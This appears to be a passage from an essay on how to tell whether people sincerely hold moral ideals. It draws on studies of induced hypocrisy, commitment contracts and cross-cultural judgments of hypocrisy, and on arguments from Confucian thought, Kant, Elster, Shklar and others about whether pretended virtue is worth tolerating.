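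The change often seems to fade. *Cognitive Dissonance and Energy Conservation* reports an experiment in which some heavy users of electricity were told that their consumption contradicted their stated attitudes. Over the next two weeks they saved more than heavy users who were told only that they used a lot, were given only tips, or were sent only a thank-you letter. In the two weeks after that, they differed reliably only from the thank-you group. Hallsworth (2025), in *The Hypocrisy Trap*, reports a much faster decline among children in Vietnam. Children who recorded a message for other schools about eating less sugar were then less likely to choose sweetened milk, but the effect was weaker if they spent 15 minutes on a questionnaire before choosing.

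Some changes do last longer. In a review of 21 studies that used dissonance to improve people's health habits, 16 found some benefit at a later follow-up, though not all of them used induced hypocrisy.

A change in behavior that fades isn't a sign of insincerity, because a weak-willed person who sincerely holds the ideal will relapse when the embarrassment passes, just as someone who changed only out of embarrassment will.

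### Living up to the ideal or repairing an image

Suppose Anna urges her friends to give more to charity, and one of them reads out her bank statement, which shows that she gives little. She will probably donate whether she wants to be generous or only to look it. Even if she reads the statement alone, she may donate to restore a flattering picture of herself. And if Aronson is right, she may sincerely want to practise what she preaches without caring much about generosity, in which case she would have been just as eager to save water if she had preached about that.

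Some findings suggest that people are responding to what others expect of them. *Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect* reports five studies with 774 participants. The more strongly participants believed in a social norm, the more they changed, apparently because they saw themselves as deviating further from it. The experiment by Mauduy and colleagues involved 80 students in France, most of whom recalled times when they had, for instance, avoided or criticized a foreign person. Participants offered more time to an anti-discrimination group after reading both that most students disapprove of discrimination and that most don't practise it than after reading only one of these statements.

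We would expect this if people wanted to fit in. But a student who sincerely wants to be fair might also learn from other people's conduct that she is doing worse than she thought.

One way to separate the motives is to have people recall their lapses privately. Stone says the procedure works best when people advocate something publicly but discover their own lapses for themselves (Medical Xpress, 2008). According to Hallsworth, exposing people in public backfires because it makes them defend themselves. He mentions an Australian study in which a hypocrisy message did more to reduce phone use while driving when people received it online than face to face.

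If people changed only to repair their reputations, a private reminder should do very little, since nobody else has learned anything. That it works is therefore some evidence that people have another motive. But the failure of public exposure doesn't show that they don't care about their reputations, because denying the charge can also protect a reputation. The shower experiment was fairly private, because the women had left the first experimenter behind and didn't know that anyone was timing them. But they expected their names to appear on posters around campus, and other women were usually in the shower room.

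Even in private, people still want to think well of themselves. Researchers can test for this by offering an easier way to feel good and seeing whether people still fix the lapse. Stone and three colleagues did something like this in *When Exemplification Fails* (1997). Students urged others to use condoms, then recalled times they hadn't used them. Most of those who could only donate to a project for homeless people did so, which suggests they were looking for any way to feel better. But when students could also buy condoms, most chose the condoms.

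The three experiments in Odou, Darke and Voisin (2019), *Promoting pro-environmental behaviours through induced hypocrisy*, give mixed evidence on whether people mean their ideals. People who had faced a gap between their words and their conduct on the environment became more generous to environmental organizations but not to humanitarian ones, so they weren't just after a general feeling of virtue. But the effect faded when they affirmed other values important to them. Thinking about one's loyalty to friends, say, does nothing for the environment, so some of the extra generosity was probably meant to relieve discomfort.

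A stricter test would have everyone affirm their other values first and wait until the discomfort had gone. Anyone who still wanted to change would not be trying to feel better. The test would miss some sincere people, because those with weak wills may need the discomfort to act.

Confronting people with the gap sometimes makes them behave worse. Hallsworth describes shoppers in Paris who signed a poster against plastic bags, recalled times when they had used them, and then took more bags at the checkout than shoppers who had only signed. They may have resented the reminder, or decided they didn't mind plastic bags after all. A researcher could find out which by asking them later, in confidence, whether they still held the ideal. Someone who gives up an ideal without regret once she sees what it would require probably never wanted to live by it.

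### Paying to be held to an ideal

A person who means an ideal but doubts her willpower can also sign a commitment contract, in which she agrees to forfeit money if she doesn't do what she says she wants to do. This is the closest practical equivalent to the button that would strengthen her will, though unlike the button, it may cost her money.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered such a contract to smokers in the Philippines. Those who accepted put their own money into a savings account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity.

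Only 11% of the smokers who received the offer accepted it. After six months, smokers who had received it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group. If the offer made no difference to the 89% who declined, it raised the chance of passing among those who signed by about 27 percentage points (0.03 ÷ 0.11). The difference between the groups persisted in surprise tests at 12 months, when the contracts were over and nobody had a deposit to lose.

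To see why signing is strong evidence, suppose a smoker values quitting at $200 and thinks a contract that forfeits $50 if she fails would raise her chance of success from 10% to 40%. Her expected gain is 0.3 × $200 = $60 and her expected loss is 0.6 × $50 = $30, so she should sign. A man who only says he wants to quit gains nothing by quitting and expects to lose the whole $50. He might still sign in front of his wife if her approval is worth more than $50 to him, but he has no reason to sign if nobody will ever know.

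Refusing is much weaker evidence. If the first smoker thinks the contract would raise her chance of quitting to only 20%, she expects to gain $20 and forfeit $40, so she declines. If she is confident she will quit without it, she sees almost nothing to gain. In either case, she could be wrong about her willpower and still sincerely want to quit. She may also doubt that the bank will return her money, or be unable to spare $50 for six months.

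Suppose 40 of every 100 smokers who say they want to quit mean it, and a quarter of those 40 sign, along with one in a hundred of the others, perhaps through a misunderstanding. Then 10.6 people sign, close to the 11% in the trial, and 10 of them are sincere. Of the 89.4 who refuse, 30 are sincere. A signature therefore raises our confidence that a smoker is sincere from 40% to 94%, while a refusal lowers it only to 34%. These figures are invented, apart from the 11%, but signing will be much stronger evidence of sincerity than refusing is of insincerity whenever most sincere people refuse and hardly any pretenders sign.

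People might also pay just because they enjoy having signed, like someone who joins a gym in January and never goes. A larger deposit makes this less likely, but it also excludes people with little money.

Smokers have obvious selfish reasons to quit, so we can't infer from the trial how many people would pay to be held to honesty or generosity. Since people say they want moral improvement less than other kinds, the share could well be below 11%. In the nearest evidence, a meta-analysis, *Committed Dishonesty* found that committing to a social norm, for instance by signing an oath, made people slightly more honest. But someone who signs an oath at a researcher's request needn't risk any money, so the finding doesn't show that people want to be bound.

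A contract for generosity would need a different penalty, such as sending Anna's deposit to a cause she dislikes, because forfeiting it to charity would itself be a donation. Ruth would refuse a contract to give $6,000 a year, just as she declined to press the button, and would see no point in one for the $2,000 she already gives. Refusal is therefore weakest as evidence about people who already live up to their ideals.

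Stone told Hallsworth that induced hypocrisy can create a "teachable moment", when people become open to solving a problem seriously. That would be a good time to help Anna change, but she might sign a contract then just to stop feeling guilty, so her signature would be weak evidence that she means her ideal. A researcher could instead let her read her record in private, wait a week, and then offer her the contract with a few days to withdraw. If she signs and doesn't withdraw, she probably wants to be more generous, and the amount she is willing to risk is a rough measure of how much she wants it.

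## Allowing for differences between cultures

An experimenter who confronts Anna with her record is counting on her being bothered that it doesn't match her professed ideals, but in parts of Asia this might bother her less. Effron, Markus and colleagues (2018), in *Hypocrisy and Culture*, cite research in which people in Asian countries expected less consistency from themselves and others than Westerners did, and felt less discomfort after choosing something that conflicted with their own preferences. If Anna lived in Jakarta and shrugged at her bank statement, we could conclude less from her reaction about whether she meant her ideals.

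### Speaking for oneself and speaking for others

Suppose an employee urges her co-workers to follow safety rules that she ignores herself. She may want a promotion, or to look better than everyone else. But Effron and colleagues point out that she may also be trying to save her co-workers from a penalty, or to help her boss introduce a new policy. In that case she is speaking to help other people and does not mean her words as a description of herself.

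How people think about the self may affect which explanation comes to mind first. *Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991) distinguishes an independent view, in which people discover and express their own inner attributes, from an interdependent view, in which they attend to others and try to fit in. Effron and colleagues say that every culture has both, but that the independent view is more prominent in North America and Western Europe and the interdependent view in most other places. People who believe in a true self behind the public one will tend to see the employee's safety talk as a mask. Those who think her roles are part of who she is will be less surprised that she speaks differently as a colleague and as a private person.

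In a parable from the Gospel of Matthew, a father asks his two sons to work in the vineyard. One says he will go but doesn't, and the other refuses but later goes. In Matthew, the son who went is the one who did what his father wanted. *The Impact of Culture on Reactions to Promise Breaches* (Friedman, Hong and colleagues, 2018) retells an Indonesian version in which the better son is the one who said yes, because he didn't contradict his father.

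They also asked 300 adults in the United States, India, South Korea and Taiwan to judge a colleague who had promised to deliver some data by Friday. Americans rated his integrity 5.9 on a seven-point scale if he delivered and 2.8 if he didn't. In the three Asian countries the ratings were 5.4 and 3.4. Asian participants also thought much less of him for breaking his promise, but the drop was about two thirds as large as among Americans.

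### Four studies of preaching and practising

Effron and colleagues tested whether people judge a misdeed more harshly when the wrongdoer has preached against it. In the first study, 88 Americans and 65 Indians read about an employee caught speeding, a journalist who plagiarized two sentences and a teacher who used cocaine on holiday. They rated each wrongdoer before and after learning that the person had warned others against the same misdeed. The Americans' moral condemnation rose by 0.69 standard deviations, and the punishment they wanted rose by 0.61. The Indians' condemnation fell by 0.33, and the punishment they wanted stayed about the same. The Indians had at first judged the misdeeds more harshly than the Americans did, so the difference wasn't due to their caring less about the misdeeds.

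But in all three stories, the preaching was part of the job. The teacher, for instance, warned pupils about drugs because the state curriculum required it. Effron and colleagues suggest that the Indians gave these people credit for doing their duty. That is plausible, but nobody requires Anna to talk about generosity, so Indians might not be as kind to her.

In the second study, 192 Americans and 186 Indians explained why the speeding employee had worked on a safe-driving campaign. On a scale from −3 (completely generous) to +3 (completely selfish), Americans averaged 0.78 and Indians 0.39, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. Participants who saw his motives as more selfish also condemned him more. But this time, learning about the campaign didn't increase the Americans' condemnation significantly more than the Indians'. Effron and colleagues think asking about motives first may have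 made people consider explanations they would otherwise have missed, but the study that best supports their account of the cultural difference in condemnation still doesn't clearly show that difference.

In the third study, 357 students in the United States, Japan and Indonesia read about a man who got caught smoking or speeding on holiday. Depending on the version, he had campaigned against the same misdeed, campaigned against the other one, or done publicity work that involved no preaching. Students in all three countries condemned him more if he had done what he preached against. Their condemnation exceeded the average for the other two versions by 1.36 standard deviations in the United States, 0.83 in Japan and 0.61 in Indonesia.

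Comparing with only the man who had preached about something else is cleaner, because as a campaigner he also scolded people who smoked only socially or drove a few miles per hour over the limit, which could make him unpopular whatever he did himself. Here the effects were 0.76, 0.33 and 0.53, and the Japanese one could be due to chance. The differences between the countries could also be due to chance, since each group had only 26 to 57 students.

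The fourth study, which is closer to real life, asked 228 business students from 46 countries how well their most recent manager's words and deeds matched, and how much they trusted that manager. Each extra point for consistency, on a five-point scale, went with 0.54 points more trust at the most independent end of a standard ranking of countries (the United States) and 0.19 points more at the least independent end (Venezuela). Differences in respect for hierarchy or in the strictness of social norms didn't seem to explain this difference. But Venezuela and 13 other countries had only one participant each, and the 0.19 is a point on a fitted line, so we shouldn't treat it as a finding about Venezuelans.

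### Status and relationships

The people in these stories mostly had respectable jobs. *Culture, Status, and Hypocrisy* (Dong, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether their status mattered, using two preregistered studies with 1,374 American and Chinese participants.

In the first study, 398 people read about a research director or an intern who had falsified data for a client, then learned that he condemned others for doing the same. After learning this, Americans rated the director's act slightly less acceptable (from 3.07 to 2.84 on a seven-point scale, a borderline result), while Chinese participants rated it more acceptable (from 3.61 to 4.21). Both groups became more lenient towards the intern.

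In the second study, 976 people judged the misdeeds of people who, for example, drove drunk or smoked in public places. These people had either preached against that particular misdeed or preached about something else. Participants rated the acts as follows, with higher numbers meaning more acceptable:

| Who judged whom | Preached about something else | Preached against the misdeed |
|---|---|---|
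| Americans judging high-status people | 3.14 | 2.55 |
| Americans judging low-status people | 2.57 | 2.93 |
| Chinese judging high-status people | 2.67 | 2.96 |
| Chinese judging low-status people | 2.80 | 2.90 |

Americans attributed more selfish motives to respected people who contradicted their own preaching than to low-status people who did, and Chinese participants did the reverse. Dong and colleagues cite evidence that people in interdependent cultures grant status partly for warmth and concern for the group, so they may assume that a respected person preaches for everyone's benefit. The Americans' leniency towards low-status people doesn't fit a general Western dislike of hypocrisy. Perhaps they assumed that the low-status person, an intern, was warning others from bitter experience.

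Participants in the first study also rated whether the director was honest, principled and sincere, and these ratings did not show the same cultural difference. Chinese participants may therefore have excused what he did without thinking him any more sincere than Americans did. This distinction matters because our question is about the person's ideals, not how bad the act was.

East Asians aren't always the more lenient judges, either. *Interdependent Versus Independent Inconsistency* (Seo, Watanabe and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments in which one person stated an opinion and somebody close to them, such as their child or spouse, acted against it. Koreans saw more hypocrisy in this than Americans did, though nobody had contradicted themselves. If a father preaches generosity and his daughter gives nothing, for example, a Korean may be more likely than an American to see hypocrisy.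 The Koreans' judgments were mild to moderate, and seemed to reflect a belief that people in close relationships share responsibility.

### Tatemae and honne

Japanese distinguishes what people say in public (*tatemae*) from what they feel (*honne*). The Asia Business Daily's *Hiding True Feelings to Spare Others* explains that the distinction is more than acting well to someone's face and differently behind their back. People usually use tatemae to avoid conflict rather than to deceive, according to Bryukhova's Russian-language article *Lying as a Norm of Politeness in Japanese Society*. Someone who never uses it may hurt others or make a conversation unpleasant by revealing too much.

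Effron and colleagues mention a related Japanese distinction between the "front" self (*omote*) and the "back" self (*ura*). Both count as authentic, but custom favours the front self when they conflict.

What a person feels may differ from what he wishes he felt, so his honne is not necessarily his true self, and his tatemae may be more than display. Suppose Kenji tells a junior colleague that he was happy to help with her report, though he resented losing his evening. The resentment is his honne, but he may also sincerely want to be someone who helps without making people feel indebted, and wish he resented it less. In that case he resembles Fred, whose hatred was real but not part of the person he hoped to become. An AI that ignored Kenji's tatemae in order to find his real values would discover his resentment but might miss the kind of person he wants to be.

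His kind words don't show that he has the ideal, though. To be polite, people have to say the same thing whether they enjoyed helping or hated it, so his colleague can't learn much from his words about how he felt.

Modesty conventions create a similar problem for questionnaires. Friedman and colleagues describe people in Taiwan who play down their achievements, hoping the listener will object. If such a person says that she isn't generous enough, she may not be expressing a wish to change. *Experimental priming of independent and interdependent activity does not affect culturally variable psychological processes* summarizes research showing that East Asians have much less of the usual tendency to rate themselves unrealistically highly, and often none. The inflated moral self-ratings that Tappin and McKay found among Americans may therefore be less common elsewhere.

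### The village worthy

East Asian traditions also object to sham virtue. Confucius (551–479 BCE) detested "village worthies", whom he called "thieves of virtue". In *Confucius's village worthies*, Winnie Sung (2021) describes them as popular people with a reputation for being conscientious, truthful and incorruptible. In a shorter account, Sung adds that they were eager to please and seemed to have whatever character their neighbours admired.

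In the *Mencius*, which records the conversations of a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, a student asks why Confucius condemned people whom their whole village considers good. Mencius answers, "If you would criticise them, you have nothing to criticise." They follow the customs of the day, and their principles look right. Sung says Mencius worried that such people would confuse others about what is truly ethical.

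The village worthy's conduct matches his words, so looking for mismatches between them wouldn't expose him. In *Xiang Yuan*, an article named after the Chinese term for village worthies, Sung calls him an "appearance-only" hypocrite. Mencius ranks him below ambitious people who constantly praise the ancients but don't live up to their own talk. Someone can therefore be quite tolerant of gaps between words and deeds and still despise people who only seem virtuous.

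Confucius also warned against relying on popularity. In Eno's (2015) translation of *The Analects of Confucius*, he says that "if the masses love someone, one must investigate the case". But he thought good people could care about praise. The *junzi*, or exemplary person, worries that he may die without a lasting good name, though in the next saying he "seeks it in himself", while the small man "seeks it in others". Adam Smith would have agreed with most of this.

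Rogacz (2022) traces how Confucian thinkers came to see trustworthiness (*xin*), a key virtue for rulers and citizens, as rooted in inner sincerity (*cheng*). These thinkers valued ritual and social roles highly and still cared whether people meant what they did, so sincerity isn't only a Western concern. We can't tell from ancient texts, though, how people in China or Korea judge their neighbours today.

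### The limits of comparing East and West

Most modern studies compare Americans with people from a few Asian countries, and attribute the differences to independence and interdependence. But the countries also differ in many other ways, such as religion, wealth and language. In their first study, Effron and colleagues asked participants how independent they were, and the answers didn't explain why Americans and Indians reacted differently. They think such questionnaires are poor measures, which may be true, but the explanation still lacks direct support from data on individuals.

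The labels "individualist" and "collectivist" are also less reliable than they may seem. In their meta-analysis *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (2002), Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier found that European Americans generally valued independence more, and felt less duty to their groups, than other people did. But they were no less collectivistic than Japanese or Koreans, and among Asians only the Chinese differed from them by a large amount. This is a problem for studies that use Japan or Korea as examples of interdependence. *Cross-Cultural Comparison of Self-Construal and Well-Being between Japan and South Korea* reports differences between those two countries, and between age groups within them.

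Other regions may fit neither description. Kitayama, Salvador and colleagues note that researchers traditionally studied North Americans and East Asians and have only recently looked further. *Neither Eastern nor Western* describes Mediterranean societies in which honour requires people to protect both their self-worth and their reputation, and predicts that people there will combine independence and interdependence in a distinctive way. Someone raised in such a society might find it artificial to separate wanting to be honourable from wanting to be seen as honourable.

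A more direct test would be to make people feel more interdependent and see whether their reactions change. The priming experiment did this for other psychological processes that vary between cultures, and found no effect. Differences between countries may also come from the methods researchers used, as they probably did for moral licensing. It seems fairly likely that Americans punish some gaps between words and deeds more than people in several Asian countries do, but the reason is much less certain.

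### Judging a person by local standards

People who tolerate a gap between someone's words and deeds may think she spoke out of duty, so their tolerance doesn't show that she is insincere or that nobody around her means what they say. But if she did speak out of duty, her words are weak evidence of her ideals. The teacher had to warn pupils about drugs whatever she thought, so we can infer little from the warning and her cocaine use about the kind of person she wants to be or whether she was pretending.

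Tolerance could also encourage pretending. Anna gained from pretending only while the chance of exposure was below 22.5%. If her neighbours were half as harsh but still rewarded her for claiming to be generous, she would benefit at any chance below 45%. Where everyone treats such claims as a courtesy, though, she also has less to gain.

Consistency across settings isn't a universal sign of a true self. Matsumoto, Yoo and Fontaine (2009), in *Hypocrisy or maturity?*, studied norms in 33 countries about showing emotion in different contexts, and found that how much people adjust to context is related to culture. According to *Cultural Self-Concept Differences*, a university course page, East Asians behave differently at work, at home and with strangers, but stay consistent within each relationship over time. So if a woman is outspoken with her friends and deferential to her parents, we shouldn't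 assume that either is an act. A better test of whether she means to be a devoted daughter would be whether she does things for her parents that neither they nor anyone else will discover.

Local customs can also provide excuses. *I agree with LGBT rights, but…* suggests that Taiwanese people with logically inconsistent attitudes may organize their views around interpersonal harmony rather than logical consistency. That may be true, but the study also links such attitudes to authoritarianism and a preference for social hierarchy, so we shouldn't accept an appeal to harmony without asking who benefits from it.

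It is therefore best to compare what a person says and does with what people in the same position ordinarily say and do. Kenji's colleagues could tell us that anyone in his place would say he was happy to help. They would probably be more impressed if he stayed late to correct the junior colleague's figures after she had gone home, and never mentioned it.

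## Deciding whether an insincere ideal is still worth keeping

The seventeenth-century French writer François de La Rochefoucauld called hypocrisy "the tribute that vice pays to virtue". Anna may not want to be generous, but by pretending to be, she concedes that generosity is the better standard, or at least that she would be embarrassed to deny it. If so, her ideal might be worth keeping even though she doesn't mean it. Philosophers and political theorists have defended hypocrisy on this and several other grounds, which are easy to confuse.

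### What a pretender concedes

La Rochefoucauld's French word was *hommage*, and WIST, a website of quotations, lists English versions with "homage" as well as "tribute". "Homage" is arguably better, because a vassal who did homage to a lord publicly acknowledged him as a superior, whatever he thought of him in private. Likewise, Anna's friends learn from her talk what they may hold her to, but not what she wants.

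She also concedes less than she seems to. She has to believe that her friends admire generosity, but she could think them fools for it. In a gang that admires brutality, a gentle man has to pretend to be brutal, so his hypocrisy is a tribute to vice. In *The Strange, Fascinating Psychology of Hypocrisy*, Hallsworth describes a milder case, a study about the founder of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. When people learned that he was faithful to his wife, they thought him more hypocritical but also more praiseworthy. People's pretenses are therefore evidence of what their audience rewards, and are evidence of what is right only if that audience admires the right things.

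La Rochefoucauld wasn't defending hypocrites. In another maxim he says that perfect courage is doing without witnesses what one would do in front of everybody, which is close to what we have been calling sincerity. A defence of hypocrisy based on his remark needs a further premise, either that pretending does some good or that trying to stop it does more harm.

### Whether pretending makes people better

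In his *Anthropology* (1798), Immanuel Kant holds that people who act out virtues for long enough gradually acquire them. He says more about how this might happen in a passage of the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that Gregory (2022) translates and discusses in *Kant's Duty to Make Virtue Widely Loved*. Courtesy, hospitality and the ability to disagree without quarrelling are "only tokens", Kant writes, but people who display them try to bring the illusion "as near as possible to the truth". They also oblige others to respond in kind, which makes virtue more popular.

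The argument has at least three premises, one of which is that the pretence fools nobody. Kant says that the illusion isn't deceptive "since everyone knows how it must be taken". That is true of Kenji's remark to his junior colleague that he was happy to help, because anyone in his office would have said the same, but not of Anna's claims, which her friends believe. Kant's argument is therefore a better defence of good manners than of hypocrisy.

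He also assumes that the manners imitate something good. Kant warned that people who care too much about respectability may think something is impermissible when it is only unusual. Gregory reads him as saying we have a duty to bring manners into line with morality, never the reverse. If the people around us admire the wrong things, years of imitating what they admire might make us worse.

Finally, acting out the ideal has to change the person who does it, as in Wei Dai's preference alteration, and the evidence on this is mixed. The improvements from induced hypocrisy often fade, and if moral licensing is real, a public show of virtue could make people's next act slightly worse. None of these studies lasted long enough to test Kant's claim, which is about years of practice. It seems likely that children learn some of their virtues by acting them out, but it is much less certain that adults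 do.

In *The Market and the Forum*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1986) examines a similar hope about politics, that public discussion will make citizens care about the common good. He finds that this theory rests on two premises. The first is that some arguments can't be made in public. Suppose a landowner wants a new road because it would double the value of his fields. He can't give that reason at a town meeting, so he talks about the safety of children walking to school. The second premise is that if he keeps doing this, he will eventually come to care about the children. Elster calls this a psychological premise and traces it to Pascal's idea that we end up with the preferences we started by faking.

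The discomfort of saying one thing and wanting another might explain the landowner's conversion. Elster thinks this argument is dangerous for the theory's supporters, because someone who changes his preferences to relieve discomfort hasn't really made up his own mind. The supporters need the landowner to be persuaded by the reasons he has been giving, which is a more demanding claim and harder to test.

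A weaker version of the argument doesn't require people to come to believe in the ideals they profess. *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (Elster, 2000), on the assemblies that wrote the American and French constitutions, refers to the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Selfish delegates have to present their demands as matters of principle. For example, a large party that would gain seats from majority voting argues that the country needs a stable government, while a small party that would gain from proportional voting argues that democracy needs broad representation.

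People who profess an ideal in public can't easily retreat from it, even if they were insincere. The American delegates of 1787 met in secret, and James Madison later explained that if they had committed themselves publicly, they would have thought consistency required them to stand their ground (quoted in Elster, 2005, *L’usage stratégique de l’argumentation*). Madison was glad to avoid this pressure because it would have stopped people from changing their minds, but it can also do some good. A small party that defends a voting system on principle will have trouble opposing that system if the party grows, and a landowner who argues for a road through his fields on grounds of safety will have trouble opposing a safer road that misses them.

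Elster also gives the best reason to doubt that this achieves much. There are usually many ways to serve the common good, and each gives some group an extra benefit. That group can then adopt an economic theory on which its favourite policy is the only way to help everyone. Elster's example is the economic theories behind the early Reagan administration. He suggests only that their supporters may have been thinking wishfully, and doesn't accuse them of insincerity. Tocqueville had similarly noticed that politicians act without conviction less often than people suppose, because they can form temporary convictions that suit their interests. In such cases the need to sound impartial changes the arguments but may have little effect on the decision.

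Publicity can also make people pretend more without making them mean what they say. The French assembly of 1789 debated in public, and its radical members insisted on roll-call votes so they could circulate their opponents' names in Paris. Many delegates were afraid, and spoke and voted for whatever the crowd wanted, against their own convictions.

The weak version of Elster's argument is plausible but limited. Having to give public reasons blocks demands that nobody can present as principled, and sometimes holds people to what they said. Both effects make the professed ideal useful to other people, even if the speaker never comes to want it.

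### Whether attacking hypocrisy does more harm

Judith Shklar's defence of hypocrisy doesn't depend on hypocrites improving. In *Ordinary Vices* (1984), she argues that cruelty is the worst thing people do and that other vices, including hypocrisy, matter less. *Resisting the avalanche*, in the London Review of Books, notes that accepting this ranking already takes a person some way towards a particular kind of liberal politics. According to Times Higher Education, Shklar thinks hypocrisy lets people wear masks and play roles, so public measures against it would be highly problematic in a liberal democracy.

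To abolish hypocrisy, a government would have to find out what its citizens really think, which would mean spying on them or forcing them to confess. People who hate hypocrisy above everything may also come to prefer a frank bully to one who is ashamed of himself. Shklar assumes that cruelty is worse than hypocrisy, which most people would accept, and that fighting hypocrisy tends to produce cruelty. The second assumption is plausible when governments or angry crowds do the fighting, but much less so when a friend asks Anna in private why she gives so little.

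Shklar also connects charges of hypocrisy with moral conflict. When two people disagree about what is right, neither can easily use a shared standard to show that the other is wrong, but each can show that the other breaks his own. Nyhan, in *Judith Shklar on hypocrisy*, found her chapter useful for understanding the dispute over Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose family disagreed about whether to keep her alive. Both sides accused each other of hypocrisy, but deciding which side was more hypocritical wouldn't have resolved whether to keep her alive.

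Other defences apply mainly to politicians. Ruth Grant, in *Hypocrisy and Integrity* (1997), observes that politicians need the voluntary help of people whose interests conflict with theirs. They can't get it by stating their own interests frankly or by relying on friendship, so unless they use force, they have to flatter and pretend a little. David Runciman, in *Political Hypocrisy* (2008), agrees that democratic politics can't do without hypocrisy, and thinks it more useful to ask which kinds do damage. He is especially wary of politicians who claim to be free of it. If Grant and Runciman are right, we have reason to tolerate some pretence from people in power, but it doesn't follow that the ideals they pretend to hold are good.

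Sigmund Freud went furthest, in a 1915 essay about the First World War. Hallsworth, in *Our Obsession with Hypocrisy Is Making Things Worse*, quotes him as saying that civilization is built on hypocrisy, because it makes people act against their instincts. Anyone who has to do so continually "may objectively be described as a hypocrite", whether or not he realizes it. By this definition, Fred would be a hypocrite if he still hated Steve but decided not to kill him. Freud assumes that Fred's hatred belongs to his real self and that his hope of being free of it doesn't, which is the point in dispute. He gives good reason to think that civilization depends on self-control, but that isn't the same as pretence.

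Hallsworth makes a more practical case. He thinks our eagerness to expose hypocrites backfires in two ways. One is that it creates more hypocrites. Accusers enjoy feeling superior but tell themselves they care only about the principle, and they demand a consistency they don't achieve. When people gathered to shout "Hypocrite!" outside the house of an adviser to Boris Johnson, whose government had broken its own pandemic rules, they weren't keeping the required distance either. About eight in ten people said they followed the rules all or nearly all the time, but only one in ten thought others did.

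Those figures suggest a double standard, though people may also have formed their view of others from news reports, which mention only those who break the rules. The figures don't show that making accusations caused the double standard.

The other danger is that if people call every small inconsistency hypocrisy, the charge becomes just another insult and nobody has much reason to fear it. Hallsworth adds that people who become convinced that their opponents only pretend to value democracy may start to justify undemocratic tactics of their own. He would criticize people who judge themselves or their own side by easier rules while claiming to treat everyone equally, and be more lenient with those who are really trying to do better and failing.

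An internet forum post, *Hufflepuff Cynicism on Hypocrisy*, suggests that attacking hypocrisy may lead people to give up the ideal sooner than the vice. Its author has no driving licence and so hesitates to advise others to get one, even though it might be good advice. Similarly, hardly anyone would recommend honesty if only perfectly honest people could. Someone who doesn't live up to what she says can close the gap by behaving better or by saying less, and saying less is easier. The author complains that the norm against hypocrisy pushes people to fit their words to their actions and leaves no room for anyone who is still trying to improve.

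The size of this danger probably depends on the ideal. Politicians lose votes if they say less about a common ideal such as honesty, so most will go on praising it however often their opponents call them hypocrites. But few people profess a demanding ideal such as giving a kidney to a stranger, and nobody thinks worse of those who keep quiet about it, so an accusation of hypocrisy may well silence people who would otherwise have gone on recommending it and perhaps eventually have done it.

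### The case for condemning hypocrites

Schaefer and Jeffers (2025) argue that the norm against hypocrisy does a job we would miss. They start from two odd features of how people judge hypocrites. Normally, we judge someone's words $w$ and his action $a$ separately and add up the results:

$$M(w,a) = m_w(w) + m_a(a)$$

Someone who shoplifts but speaks up for human rights has done one bad thing and one good thing. But suppose you think that eating meat is fine and that veganism is admirable. You will probably still think less of a person who preaches veganism and eats meat, even though you disapprove of neither the preaching nor the eating. Adding up your judgments of the two would count in her favor, so your judgment of her isn't their sum.

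To explain this, they imagine a vegan organization that wants to hire a committed vegan for a comfortable job. Meat-eaters can also apply and say in the interview that they are vegans. An applicant gets 1 if she is hired and 0 if she isn't. The interviewer gets 1 if he hires a vegan, 0 if he hires a meat-eater, and something in between if he hires nobody. Suppose that value is 0.6 and 40% of the applicants are vegans.

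If lying has no penalty, everyone claims to be a vegan and the interviewer learns nothing from the claim. His expected payoff from hiring someone is only 0.4, so he hires nobody, and the real vegans lose out along with the pretenders.

Now suppose a meat-eater who poses as a vegan can expect to lose $c$ through the anger of people who find out. If $c$ is 1.2, she ends up with −0.2 even if she gets the job, so she is better off telling the truth. Then only vegans claim to be vegans, and the interviewer can hire anyone who makes the claim. With a single applicant, his expected payoff is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76, up from 0.6, and vegans get the job.

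Claims become reliable in this way whenever $c$ is greater than 1, the value of the job to the applicant. If liars are caught one time in ten, the penalty must be greater than the value of ten such jobs.

This would explain both oddities. If professing an ideal made up for bad conduct, pretenders could earn credit just by talking, and the talk would stop being informative. If only people who disapproved of meat objected to false vegans, there would be fewer people to deter them. Schaefer and Jeffers don't recommend the harshest possible penalties, because blaming people takes effort and has other drawbacks. People also differ in how much they mind blame, so any realistic penalty will deter only some pretenders.

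A commenter on *Hufflepuff Cynicism on Hypocrisy* points out that pretence can also harm people who take the pretender seriously, which the model leaves out. Suppose Anna's friend Tom hears her talk and starts giving away a tenth of his salary. Tom gives up money for an ideal that Anna never accepted, while she keeps hers and gains the reputation. If he can't keep it up, he also feels guilty. Even if the ideal is good, Tom might reasonably have wanted to know that the person urging it on him had decided it wasn't worth the sacrifice.

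The model explains well why we need some norm against hypocrisy, but it leaves out weak-willed people. If a woman who sincerely wants to be a vegan keeps giving in to cheese but admits her lapses, Schaefer and Jeffers would expect her to be treated more gently. But if vegans give jobs or friendship to anyone who says she believes in veganism and struggles with it, meat-lovers will say it too, and the interviewer will again be unable to tell who is sincere.

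The real penalty for hypocrisy may also be too small. Schaefer and Jeffers note that people judge hypocrites more harshly than ordinary liars, but the politician who had preached perfect honesty lost only slightly more support than the one who had said nothing.

Schaefer and Jeffers acknowledge that people misuse the norm. Much of the criticism of Al Gore for living luxuriously while campaigning on the environment came from commentators who normally see nothing wrong with large houses and jets. They probably wanted to discredit an opponent, and Schaefer and Jeffers say such accusations can increase polarization and break down trust. The accusations may still deter other pretenders. Schaefer and Jeffers suggest giving extra credit to people who expose hypocrisy on their own side, since they have something to lose.

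On this point they are not far from Hallsworth, who also wants people to be choosier about whom they accuse. Much of the remaining dispute is about how many of the people who fall short are pretending. The forum post is written with friends in mind, who mean well and have some flaws. The commenter replies that this assumption is false in any group of more than about 20 people. The post's author concedes that hypocrisy matters when someone is making rules for others, because it is hard to stop him from favouring himself.

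Roughly one student in five pretended in Defever's coin experiment. That is too many to ignore, but at that rate we would often be wrong if we treated everyone who fell short of an ideal as a pretender. It therefore makes sense to condemn people for false claims that get them power or trust, and to be gentler about failures they don't hide.
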